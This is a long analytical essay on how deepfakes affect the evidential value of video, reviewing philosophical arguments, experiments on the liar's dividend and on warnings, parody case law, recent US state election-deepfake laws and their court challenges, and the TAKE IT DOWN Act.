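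Harris points out that fakes weaken trust in a given video only if they are convincing to the viewer and relevant to what the video shows. Pornographic deepfakes, for example, do little to undermine footage of a politician giving a speech. Harris also argues that the fakes needn't exist. In one of his examples, a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of the politician using a slur, but drop the plan when genuine footage of the politician doing so turns up. Viewers of the genuine footage could easily have been watching a fake.

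The ability to make fakes doesn't by itself make recordings useless as evidence, however. Film studios have been able to fake video for decades and people can always lie, yet video and testimony remain useful. Harris concludes that the strength of the evidence depends on how likely relevant fakes are, given people's abilities and motives. Footage of a politician using a slur is therefore weaker evidence than footage of the same politician uttering a platitude, which hardly anyone would bother to fake. The likelihood ratio gives the same result, because its denominator, the probability of the footage existing if the event didn't happen, differs from one event to another.

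*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* sets a stricter standard, arguing that one sophisticated deepfake may make even true beliefs from online videos "unsafe" if viewers could easily have come across it. On many accounts, unsafe beliefs aren't knowledge. This may be right about the word "knowledge", but it is a poor guide to how much to trust a video, because one fake among millions of genuine clips barely weakens the evidence that a video provides.

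### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, examines how recordings affect the reliability of what people say. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks recordings have a more important effect on people who are never caught. Anyone who talks about a public event knows that a camera may have captured it, which gives them a reason to be truthful and careful.

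That reason weakens if people can dismiss any recording as a fake. Rini imagines Nixon claiming that voice software had produced the tape. Even if most people rejected the claim, they would learn from the public argument that tapes no longer settle questions. After enough such disputes, a recording would be only as trustworthy as its maker, like a painting, and so could no longer serve as an independent check on testimony.

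The obvious objection is that photographs have survived a century of retouching. Stalin's staff removed disgraced comrades from official pictures, and photo-editing software has been cheap for decades. Rini gives four replies:

- Moving pictures feel more like reality than photographs do, so losing confidence in them may be more of a shock.
- Machine learning lets fakers respond quickly when someone asks for more evidence. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. These were convincing because nobody could have faked both so quickly.
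- Fakers can produce videos in bulk, until people stop trusting any source.
- People have been able to check doubtful photographs against video, which may be why trust in photographs survived.

The last reply is the most persuasive, because video has no equally good backup of its own. But that doesn't mean trust in video has to collapse.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) compares trusting a recording to trusting a thermometer. Both are reasonable because the people who make and operate the equipment mostly follow good rules. Fakers break those rules, but so do people who edit footage misleadingly or post it out of context. Deepfakes therefore make an existing problem worse rather than creating a new kind.

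The history supports this. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of people with ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph now. In the following decades newspapers routinely touched up their pictures, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked. News photographs became more trustworthy after press photographers made faking a professional disgrace, though it was no harder to do. Habgood-Coote's other reassurance has held up less well. The deepfakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin that circulated in 2022 were laughably bad, but by 2026 viewers flagged some generated clips as fake no more often than real ones.

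Harris argues in *Video on demand* (2021) that a video's power as evidence has always come partly from its source. A careful source can raise the likelihood ratio because it will rarely publish a fake confession, even if anonymous accounts post them every day. If the local paper interviews the waiter, examines the phone and then publishes the video, the ratio may return to around 900. Reliable records of where a file came from could have a similar effect.

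But this solution shifts power to people with trusted outlets. Rini observes that phone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that didn't believe them. A waiter who filmed the bribe would lose that advantage if the local paper ignored them. Harris also accepts that people who rely on a few trusted sources will miss some true things.

Much of this debate is about what might happen. Rini calls her own predictions speculative, and *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, describes abundant speculation about the harms of deepfakes. Experiments can at least test whether people now disbelieve genuine recordings.

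### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit that dishonest people get from public awareness of fakes. As more people learn that video and audio can be convincingly faked, someone caught on a genuine recording has a better chance of escaping blame by calling it a deepfake. Even in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

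Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested how well it works for politicians to dismiss real scandals as fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Two of the politicians came from each main party, and none was in office or running for it. Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. A control group read no reply.

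Two of the experiments compared people who read about the scandal with people who watched it on video. The table shows how many standard deviations the false claim moved support for the politician, relative to saying nothing.

| Scandal and type of reply | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, appeal to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text, blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video, appeal to uncertainty | No significant change | No significant change |
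| Video, blaming opponents | No significant change | +0.14 |

The effect on readers was substantial for a single short statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a reply falsely calling the story misinformation. These claims swayed members of the politician's own party, independents and even members of the other party.

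It is less clear that the claims worked by making people doubt the scandal. Three experiments that compared the claims with silence found no significant effect on belief. In a fourth, which asked a clearer question, the share who believed that the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Trust in the media did not fall in any of the four. In the remaining experiment, alleging misinformation won slightly more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of the dividend may therefore come simply from denying things, which liars have always been able to do.

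The difference between text and video fits Fallis's account. A written report of a remark is easy to invent, so readers have some reason to accept a denial, while a video was still strong evidence in 2021. However, the replies weren't quite equivalent, because the reply to the text denied the story, while the reply to the video alleged that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim. Schiff and colleagues also cropped news banners out of the videos, so viewers had less information about the source than usual.

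The result for video is reassuring, but it is also the one most likely to have changed, because participants had not seen what current video generators can do. The share who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments in the table, and the only successful denial of a video came in the later one. That experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, a politician's false denial made viewers more suspicious of a genuine clip, which is another reason not to assume that video is safe from such denials.

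People also dismiss genuine footage when no one is trying to deceive them. When Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke, some opponents said it was a deepfake, and the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Rini thinks the video was probably genuine.

### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Warnings meant to protect people from deepfakes could also make them doubt genuine footage. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this in two 2020 experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In the first, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some participants read a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say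 things they never said. The warning didn't indicate whether the video was fake.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the two videos apart. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in response bias towards "fake" without an improvement in sensitivity.

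The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. It also caused a fall of 14 percentage points in the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion. The warning was accurate, but it left some voters with a false belief about his record.

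Ternovski and colleagues caution that people don't usually read an alarming warning directly above a video, and that the effect may fade. Political deepfakes were rare in 2020, so the extra doubt was mostly misplaced. Now that convincing fakes are easier to make, some extra doubt is reasonable. If half of such videos are fake, a voter whose confidence in one drops from 99% to 50% has lost useful evidence but hasn't made a mistake. Excessive doubt is a separate harm, and more accurate information about how common fakes are could reduce it.

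Even officials can overestimate the danger of deepfakes. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic specialists found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

### Whether labelled imitations add to the harm

On Fallis's account, a fake that viewers can recognise as fake doesn't make real videos less informative. The satirist's captioned confession does no damage to the waiter's uncaptioned video, as long as the caption stays attached and viewers understand it. The felt puppet does no damage even without a caption. Realism therefore matters here in a way it doesn't for a single labelled clip, because only convincing fakes can be mistaken for genuine footage. The damage comes from those that reach people without any sign that they are fake.

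Captions often get lost, so harmless imitations can still reduce trust in real recordings. In the example of the 1,000 mayors, when faking was difficult, there were 9 real videos of bribery and almost no fakes. If satirists then made 30 flawless, captioned videos of honest mayors taking bribes, and 3 of them later circulated without captions, a voter who saw an uncaptioned video should be only about 74% confident that it was real, down from 99%, although nobody meant to deceive anyone. If the satirists had written "satire" across the picture and the word had survived copying, the figure would have stayed at 99%.

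Labelled fakes also show people what the technology can do. The comedian Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed made the fake Obama video that Vaccari and Chadwick used in their experiment. It was meant as a warning, and it had more than 8 million views on YouTube by the time Ternovski and colleagues wrote about it. The experiments by Ternovski and colleagues used a written warning, so they don't show that this video made anyone distrust real footage, but its message is much the same. Harris suggests that even obvious fakes may make people reluctant to believe what they see online. He also thinks access to known fakes could help people learn to recognise others, though this will help less as the visible flaws disappear.

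A labelled fake could also help someone falsely deny a particular real recording. If the waiter's video appears a month after the satirist's, the mayor can truthfully say that a fake video of the same scene already exists. That would probably make the mayor's denial more persuasive, especially to people who saw how convincing the satire looked. The satirist can reduce the risk by keeping the original online with its caption, so anyone can check that the waiter's video is a different recording.

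## How parody law asks what a reasonable viewer would believe

If the mayor sued the satirist over the fake confession, the judge or jury in an American court would ask what an ordinary, sensible person would take the video to be asserting, not how realistic it was or how many townspeople believed it. This is the *reasonable-viewer test*, or the reasonable-reader test for print. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kamala Harris, Satire, and Where the Wild Things Are*, the law professor Eugene Volokh explains that judges apply it to libel, impersonation and threats. Libel requires a false factual claim about somebody. If a reasonable person would recognise the words as a joke, the speaker hasn't made such a claim, so satirists don't need a special defence.

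The reasonable-viewer test fits the signal claim better than the realism claim, because it concerns what viewers would understand rather than what they could detect. Because the reasonable viewer is hypothetical, judges have to decide what this person knows, how carefully they look, and whether they see the page and caption or only the clip.

### The preacher and the liqueur advertisement

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In the real campaign, celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. *Hustler* copied the layout, added a photograph of the television preacher Jerry Falwell, and invented an interview in which he said he had lost his virginity to his mother in an outhouse while drunk. Small print at the bottom of the page labeled it a parody, not to be taken seriously.

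Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the interview for fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures can't win damages for the distress a parody causes unless the parody contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. The justices worried that jurors asked to decide whether a caricature was "outrageous" would punish the ones they disliked. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) quotes their view that American political debate would have been much poorer without satirical cartoons, which date back to one depicting George Washington as an ass.

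The page looked like a real advertisement, so readers had to recognise the parody from the story, the small print and the magazine's reputation. Falwell's distress didn't depend on anyone believing the story, so the case illustrates the independent-harm claim. Without denying that he had suffered, the Court decided that public figures must tolerate such harm for the sake of free debate. Private people have stronger legal claims, so the ruling probably offers little protection to someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate.

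### A six-year-old in shackles

Judges can disagree completely about what a reasonable person would think. Volokh's favourite illustration is *New Times v. Isaacks* (Texas Supreme Court, 2004). Authorities in one Texas county had detained a 13-year-old for five days over a school assignment, a scary story about shooting a teacher and two classmates. The *Dallas Observer*, a weekly newspaper, responded with an invented article about a six-year-old jailed for her book report on the children's book *Where the Wild Things Are*. It named the real judge and prosecutor and made up quotations for both. In the article, officials put the girl in ankle shackles after learning that she had once sprayed a boy with pineapple juice, and a religious group with the initials GOOF demanded changes to children's books.

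The judge and the prosecutor sued for libel. The trial judge and three appeal judges ruled against the newspaper. The appeal judges pointed out that the article was the lead story in the news section, quoted the people a reporter would have quoted, and appeared soon after the real arrest with no disclaimer. The Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed their decision. It held that the reasonable reader "is no dullard" and can tell satire from sincerity when considering an article as a whole. The Supreme Court gave more weight to the article's absurd content than to its news format, which the appeal judges had emphasized.

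The Texas Supreme Court also held that the newspaper could win even if some readers were fooled, "as they inevitably will be". It gave two examples of people taking articles from *The Onion* seriously. The *Beijing Evening News* reported that Congress was threatening to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof, and a Michigan sheriff's department issued an urgent warning about telemarketing by al-Qaida. If every such mistake counted against the writer, almost all deadpan satire would be at legal risk.

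### The Parma police page

*The Onion* made its own argument about parody in an Ohio case. In March 2016, Anthony Novak created a Facebook page that copied the name and picture of the Parma police department's page. His posts included a job advertisement discouraging minorities from applying and an offer of free abortions in a police van, and the page's slogan was "We no crime". When the department warned the public about the fake page, Novak copied the warning onto it. He also deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake. He took it down within 12 hours, but the police arrested him and he spent four days in jail. A jury later acquitted him of disrupting police operations.

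Novak then sued the city and the officers. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against him because the officers could reasonably have believed that copying the warning and deleting the comments weren't protected speech. Novak asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and *The Onion* filed a brief supporting him. It argued that readers first take a parody for an ordinary news story or police notice, then notice that something is wrong and laugh at having been taken in. A label at the top, it said, would spoil the joke by preventing the initial mistake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

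If *The Onion* is right, some parodists do deceive people in the strict sense, because they intend readers to hold a false belief for a moment. This deception resembles that of Parrhasius's painted curtain and is usually as harmless. But the argument only protects parodies that contain signs of the joke. Someone who watches a flawless, uncaptioned video of the mayor confessing to a plausible crime may never realize it is fake. Novak's deletion of comments is harder to defend than his posts for the same reason. The posts contained evidence that the page was a joke, but the deleted comments would have helped readers who had missed that evidence.

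### Likeness and difference

Courts in copyright and trade mark cases have had to decide how closely a parody may copy its target. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which concerned 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the US Supreme Court accepted that parodists must borrow enough for the audience to recognise the original. It held that a commercial parody can be fair use, meaning copying that needs no permission. It also saw no reason to require parodies to carry a label that would "state the obvious".

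*Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023) was about Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. Its label replaced "Old No. 7" with "Old No. 2 on your Tennessee carpet". Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a successful parody must contrast with its target as well as resemble it, and that a parody that does so seldom confuses buyers. The toy maker still lost the special protection it wanted, because it was using the imitation as its own brand. When the case returned to a lower court, the judge found in 2025 that buyers were unlikely to be confused, but blocked the toy anyway for harming the whiskey's reputation. Trade mark law therefore recognises a kind of harm without deception for which Falwell could not recover in *Hustler*.

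The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar definition in *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014). Johan Deckmyn, a politician in a Flemish nationalist party, had handed out calendars whose cover was based on a *Suske en Wiske* comic book. In the original, a character scatters coins to a crowd. Deckmyn's version replaced him with the mayor of Ghent and showed the people picking up the coins with veils or dark skin. The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work "while being noticeably different from it", and must express humour or mockery. It doesn't need to make fun of the work it copies or name its source. The court also said the comic's owners had a legitimate interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message.

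These cases are about songs, brands and comics rather than faked events, but the same two requirements create a problem for realistic video. A parody of the mayor has to resemble the mayor enough for viewers to know who it is about, yet differ visibly enough for them to know it is a parody. As the video becomes more realistic, the likeness improves but the visible difference shrinks. If the video is flawless, the difference has to come from its content or from how it is presented.

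Written parody has always been in this position. A fake article can use the same typeface and layout as a real one, as the *Dallas Observer*'s did, so writers have to rely on absurdity or on readers knowing the publication. Video parodies used to look different from the real thing without any effort by their makers, because no puppet or impressionist looks exactly like the mayor. The old cases about print are therefore a good guide to flawless video, although people usually have more reason to trust a recording than an article.

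The satirist's script is badly suited to this test because mayors do sometimes take bribes, and a sensible stranger couldn't tell from the confession itself that it is a joke. If the fake mayor admitted to accepting 400 garden gnomes and promised to consult them on planning applications, most viewers would get the joke without a caption. A satirist who invents a believable crime has to make it much clearer from the context that the video is parody.

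### California and the Harris video

American judges have begun to apply these ideas to deepfakes. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published an altered campaign advertisement in which a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video the same day in a post that received more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal.

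In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which restricted "materially deceptive" election content. The term covered digitally made or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing such media of a candidate during the 120 days before an election if it was reasonably likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances. Almost anyone who received it could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text.

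Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the law. Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of it in his *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Mendez agreed with Kohls that the notice would cover the whole frame and make the video almost unwatchable. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", but said a more modest labelling rule might be constitutional. He left in place a rule requiring audio to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end and every two minutes in between.

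*The Babylon Bee*, a Christian satirical website, later joined the case. In August 2025, Mendez ruled for the satirists in the same court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Because AB 2839 singled out speech about elections, it had to pass *strict scrutiny*, under which a state must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so. Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the 2024 robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. But he found several problems with the law:

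- It restricted fakes that hurt a candidate and left flattering ones alone, so it favoured one viewpoint over another.
- It didn't require anyone to have been harmed, as libel law generally does, and it let people sue who had only received the content.
- California hadn't shown that fact-checking, education or narrower laws would fail. The state could have restricted lies about when and where to vote, for example, or let only the injured candidates sue.
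- Nobody could predict which fakes were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects, since the same video might please one group of voters and offend another.

Mendez also rejected the labelling rule for satire, including the audio rule that had survived in 2024. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and that the government can't force speakers to add a message that drowns out their own. Keeping only the satire label would have been even stranger, because California would then have required notices on jokes but not on malicious fakes. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that earlier that month Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election.

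### Did the law cover the joke at all?

Volokh thinks the Harris video doesn't meet AB 2839's definition of "materially deceptive" content. Its narrator calls Joe Biden senile and says that a "deep state puppet" taught her to hide her incompetence. Any careful viewer would realise that Harris wouldn't put this in her own advertisement. If a reasonable person wouldn't take the video for an authentic record, it falls outside the definition and the labelling rule doesn't apply.

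California made a similar argument in 2025, but Mendez disagreed. He concluded that the satirists' videos "falsely appear[ed] … authentic" because they used AI to reproduce politicians' voices and ordinary people had mistaken the videos for real ones. The words he left out of that quotation include "to a reasonable person", which mean that a video doesn't meet the definition just because a voice sounds authentic or some people were fooled. Mendez's reading depends on whether the voice is convincing, which is close to the realism claim, while Volokh's depends on whether the whole video makes the joke clear, which is close to the signal claim. Volokh's reading of the definition is better, and it is also the one judges have long used in libel cases.

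Satirists still had reason to worry about the law, and even those with a good defence would have had to pay a lawyer to make it. Newsom had said that the law would make the video illegal, and California's lawyers had argued in 2024 that a voter could have thought the video was real. At the 2025 hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered it. Volokh also points out that an earlier draft exempted all satire, so a judge might have concluded that legislators meant the final version to cover some of it.

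The claim that labels ruin jokes is only partly convincing. Kohls labelled his own video a parody in the title, and *Hustler* printed a disclaimer under Falwell's interview, apparently without ruining either. Calvert notes that *The Babylon Bee* introduces itself as "the world's best satire site". These satirists object to government-written notices that cover the picture or come before the punchline. Mendez gave no evidence about how audiences react to different labels, though a notice that fills the screen would obviously ruin a video. A short notice at the end would let people enjoy being fooled for a moment, as *The Onion* recommends, but it is easy to cut off. Large labels inside the picture are the most likely to survive copying, but they also interfere most with the joke.

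### Hawaii, Montana and New Mexico

Other states have written different definitions, and satirists and political groups have challenged those laws too.

| Law | Fakes it covers | When it applies | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Digital fakes a reasonable person would take for an authentic record | From 120 days before an election, and for some content until 60 days after | Judge barred enforcement against the plaintiffs in August 2025 |
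| Hawaii Act 191 | Digital fakes that would make a reasonable viewer believe the person said or did what they show | From February of an election year until the general election | Judge struck it down in January 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | AI content about a candidate or party, meant to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters | The 60 days before an election | Judge temporarily barred enforcement against the plaintiffs in September 2026 |
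| New Mexico HB 182 | AI-generated or altered political advertisements, with a separate offence of distributing fakes to mislead voters | All year for labels, and 90 days before an election for the separate offence | *The Babylon Bee* sued in August 2026 |

California's definition depends on whether viewers would think the recording is real, while Hawaii's depends on whether they would believe the event happened. A fake can meet one definition without meeting the other. In the experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, viewers found a deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen hard to believe but still moved towards its message. Such a fake fits Hawaii's definition better than California's. Neither definition covers an obvious joke, however realistic it looks.

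Hawaii banned distributing such fakes in political advertisements with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The law exempted labelled fakes, but a video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered existing footage also had to tell viewers where to find the original. *The Babylon Bee* and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident, challenged the law. O'Brien planned to post AI images of Donald Trump endorsing Josh Green, Hawaii's Democratic governor, and of Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled".

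Judge Shanlyn Park found that Hawaii had a compelling interest in its elections but that its deepfake law restricted too much speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* reproduces much of Park's reasoning. Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help, but said it would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state can't restrict speech just because it's more efficient. Hawaii also conceded that much of what it had banned was already unprotected defamation, which made the new law look unnecessary. Park also found the wording too vague, because speakers had to guess what officials would later think was risky.

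The Montana case began when a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags, preferred pronouns and other details, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Three candidates complained to Chris Gallus, the state's commissioner of political practices, who began investigating. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, then sued. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reports that Gallus later decided the flyers hadn't needed a disclaimer because they were satirical.

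That decision shows how broadly satire can be defined. A candidate holding a pride flag is less absurd than a six-year-old in shackles, and a voter who found the flyer in a letterbox could easily think the picture was real. Other details on the flyers may have made the joke clearer. But the added flag may still have misled voters about a candidate's views, even if the flyer counts as satire.

Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on 16 September 2026. The ruling cleared the way for the committee's general election advertising, according to Lutey (2026) in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. Watters held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was probably too broad. The order is provisional and protects only the committee and Bartel, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. AI Challenge Watch lists no appeal.

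New Mexico's law separates labelling from deception more clearly. According to The Washington Times (2026), the deception offence applies only to people who know that a fake misrepresents someone and intend to mislead voters. A sincere satirist wouldn't intend that, but satire is exempt only if it carries the AI disclaimer. *The Babylon Bee* objects to the disclaimer itself, which the state requires all year. Its lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom say in *Babylon Bee sues New Mexico for outlawing AI to create political satire* (2026) that fines can reach $20,000.

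The site had already posted a fake tourism advertisement in which an AI version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice, says that his court rules against any "amendment that lets people do things". In its complaint, the site argues that the label spoils such jokes as they begin, according to The Piñon Post's *Babylon Bee says NM law ‘spoils the joke’* (2026). Thomson's line is absurd enough that a reasonable viewer would recognise the joke without a label. New Mexico's rule is broader than the reasonable-viewer test because it can require a label even on a joke that would mislead no reasonable viewer. The site asked for a preliminary injunction on the day it sued (The Babylon Bee, *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum*, 2026).

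The rulings in California, Hawaii and Montana come from trial judges and don't bind other courts. The Montana challengers, Accountability in State Government (2026), relied on the first two rulings and complained that the state hadn't explained why those rulings were wrong. But in February 2026, a federal appeals court let Minnesota keep enforcing a 2023 ban on election deepfakes while a case against it continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court did so because the legislator who challenged the ban had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, so the decision doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

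### The case for regulating election deepfakes

The states' best argument is that more speech, the usual remedy for false speech, may work badly against realistic fakes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American research group, made this argument in support of California in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*. It contrasted deepfakes with the lie in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The government could expose such lies by publishing a list of everyone who had received the medal. But no government could publish a list of everything a politician has said, and a voter who looks for other evidence may find that it is fake too.

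EPIC adds that corrections often come too late, and that recommendation algorithms may keep them from reaching the people who need them. The experiments on fact-checks and warnings partly support this, since neither reliably undid the damage to the person shown. Mendez relied partly on an expert who described X's Community Notes and the chatbot Grok as working alternatives. These tools may reduce the number of people who believe a fake, but that leaves much of the harm unrepaired.

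The satirists' experts replied, with good reason, that written lies are also persuasive and spread quickly. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, an invented scandal deceived about as many readers as viewers. If states may not ban most political lies in print, they need a reason to treat video differently. One plausible reason is that recordings are hard to check against reality, but how hard depends on the kind of fake. A politician can often disprove a fake recording of a public speech by pointing to other recordings of the event, but a supposedly secret recording from a bar is much harder to disprove.

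EPIC also argued that many uses of AB 2839 resembled restrictions that courts already accept. States can punish people who impersonate officials, and courts have stopped people from using someone's name for political advantage without permission, as in a 1941 Oregon case where a business had signed a man's name to a letter urging the governor to veto a bill. A deepfake of an election official giving the wrong voting date is similar, as is a fabricated endorsement. EPIC wanted Mendez to uphold the whole law or at least remove only the unconstitutional parts. He did neither because he found that the law's discrimination between viewpoints and speakers affected all of it.

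EPIC's brief took no position on whether California could apply the law to Kohls and the other satirists. That was sensible, because its best arguments are about fakes that people can't distinguish from reality, and don't support labeling obvious jokes. A law against knowingly using a fake official to give voters false instructions would answer most of EPIC's concerns about voting without affecting Kohls or *The Babylon Bee*. It wouldn't help the mayor, though, or a candidate shown in a convincing fake confession two days before the vote. Defamation law might help them eventually, but probably not before the election.

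### Whose judgement counts as reasonable

A court that treats everyone who believes a fake as unreasonable will protect satire but fail many ordinary people. Viewers of the recent DF26 deepfakes missed almost half of them even when looking for fakes, so a reasonable person can't be someone who is much better at spotting them. When a video is flawless, judges should assume that the viewer can't see that it is fake, and ask whether its content or setting would have made that clear.

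The answer depends on what the viewer knows. Trump endorsing Governor Green, a Democrat, is an obvious joke to someone who follows Hawaiian politics, but merely surprising to someone who doesn't know Green's party. Conservatives and liberals who watched Stephen Colbert disagreed about whether he meant what he said, though neither group was being careless. Volokh warns that judges' own political opinions may affect their view of what a reasonable person would think during a heated campaign.

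Courts could survey people to find out what they believe, and American judges often accept consumer surveys in trade mark cases. In the Jack Daniel's case, a survey found that 29% of potential buyers were likely to be confused by the toy. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned against relying too heavily on surveys about parodies, because people may wrongly think that a parody needs the company's permission and so say that the company approved it. The Texas Supreme Court rejected polling readers in libel cases. Even with a survey, someone would still have to decide what percentage of people may be fooled before a parody becomes unlawful.

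*The Onion* could hardly publish anything if the standard were the most gullible viewer. Volokh describes a suggestion that a political advertisement should be "clear all along" as satire, which would rule out the momentary mistake that *The Onion* considers essential. But if the standard were an expert who knows every satirical account, a fake that deceives most of a town could count as an obvious joke.

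Courts should also consider where people saw the video. In the earlier example, only 2% of viewers on the satirist's own page believed the mayor's confession. A court could reasonably call those viewers careless and protect the satirist. But calling the 20,000 people who believed a stranger's "leaked" copy unreasonable would be odd, because the stranger had presented it as genuine. A court could therefore excuse the satirist and still hold the stranger responsible for posting the same video.

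Sharing a parody without explicitly lying about it is harder to judge. Musk's post called the Harris video "amazing" and added a laughing emoji, but didn't repeat the word "parody". The narrator's words still made the joke clear. If Kohls had written a believable speech instead, the emoji would have been a very weak sign of parody, since people also laugh at real gaffes.

Public awareness of deepfakes could also weaken a definition like Hawaii's, under which a fake is deceptive only if a reasonable viewer would believe that the event happened. If convincing fakes became so common that sensible people suspended judgement about every unfamiliar clip, even a malicious fake might no longer meet the definition, although many less cautious people would still believe it. Judges could avoid this by asking whether a reasonable viewer would think that the video was *presented* as a genuine recording.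 Under that test, the stranger's "leaked" copy would be deceptive and the satirist's captioned video would not, however many fakes were in circulation.

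## Laws that apply only when a fake looks real

Under the reasonable-viewer test, even a crude fake can be defamatory if its story is believable. Several newer laws cover only fakes that look real. Their definitions differ on who has to be fooled, and one doesn't require anyone to be fooled.

### Sexual images

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people online without their consent, whether genuine or fake. It calls the fakes "digital forgeries" and defines them as intimate pictures or videos of an identifiable person, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person viewing them as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". When the victim is an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm, which can be purely psychological, and the image must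 not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18.

Congress made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake only if it looks real enough to deceive, but the offense doesn't require anyone to believe the picture is real. Congress therefore accepted that sexual deepfakes do harm even when they deceive no one.

The Act doesn't mention labels. A caption under the picture probably makes no difference, because the test compares the picture itself with an authentic one. The word "fake" written across the image is a harder case, since anyone viewing the image "as a whole" would see it. A court could decide that the word doesn't change how realistic the body looks. That reading fits the law's purpose better, but courts often resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

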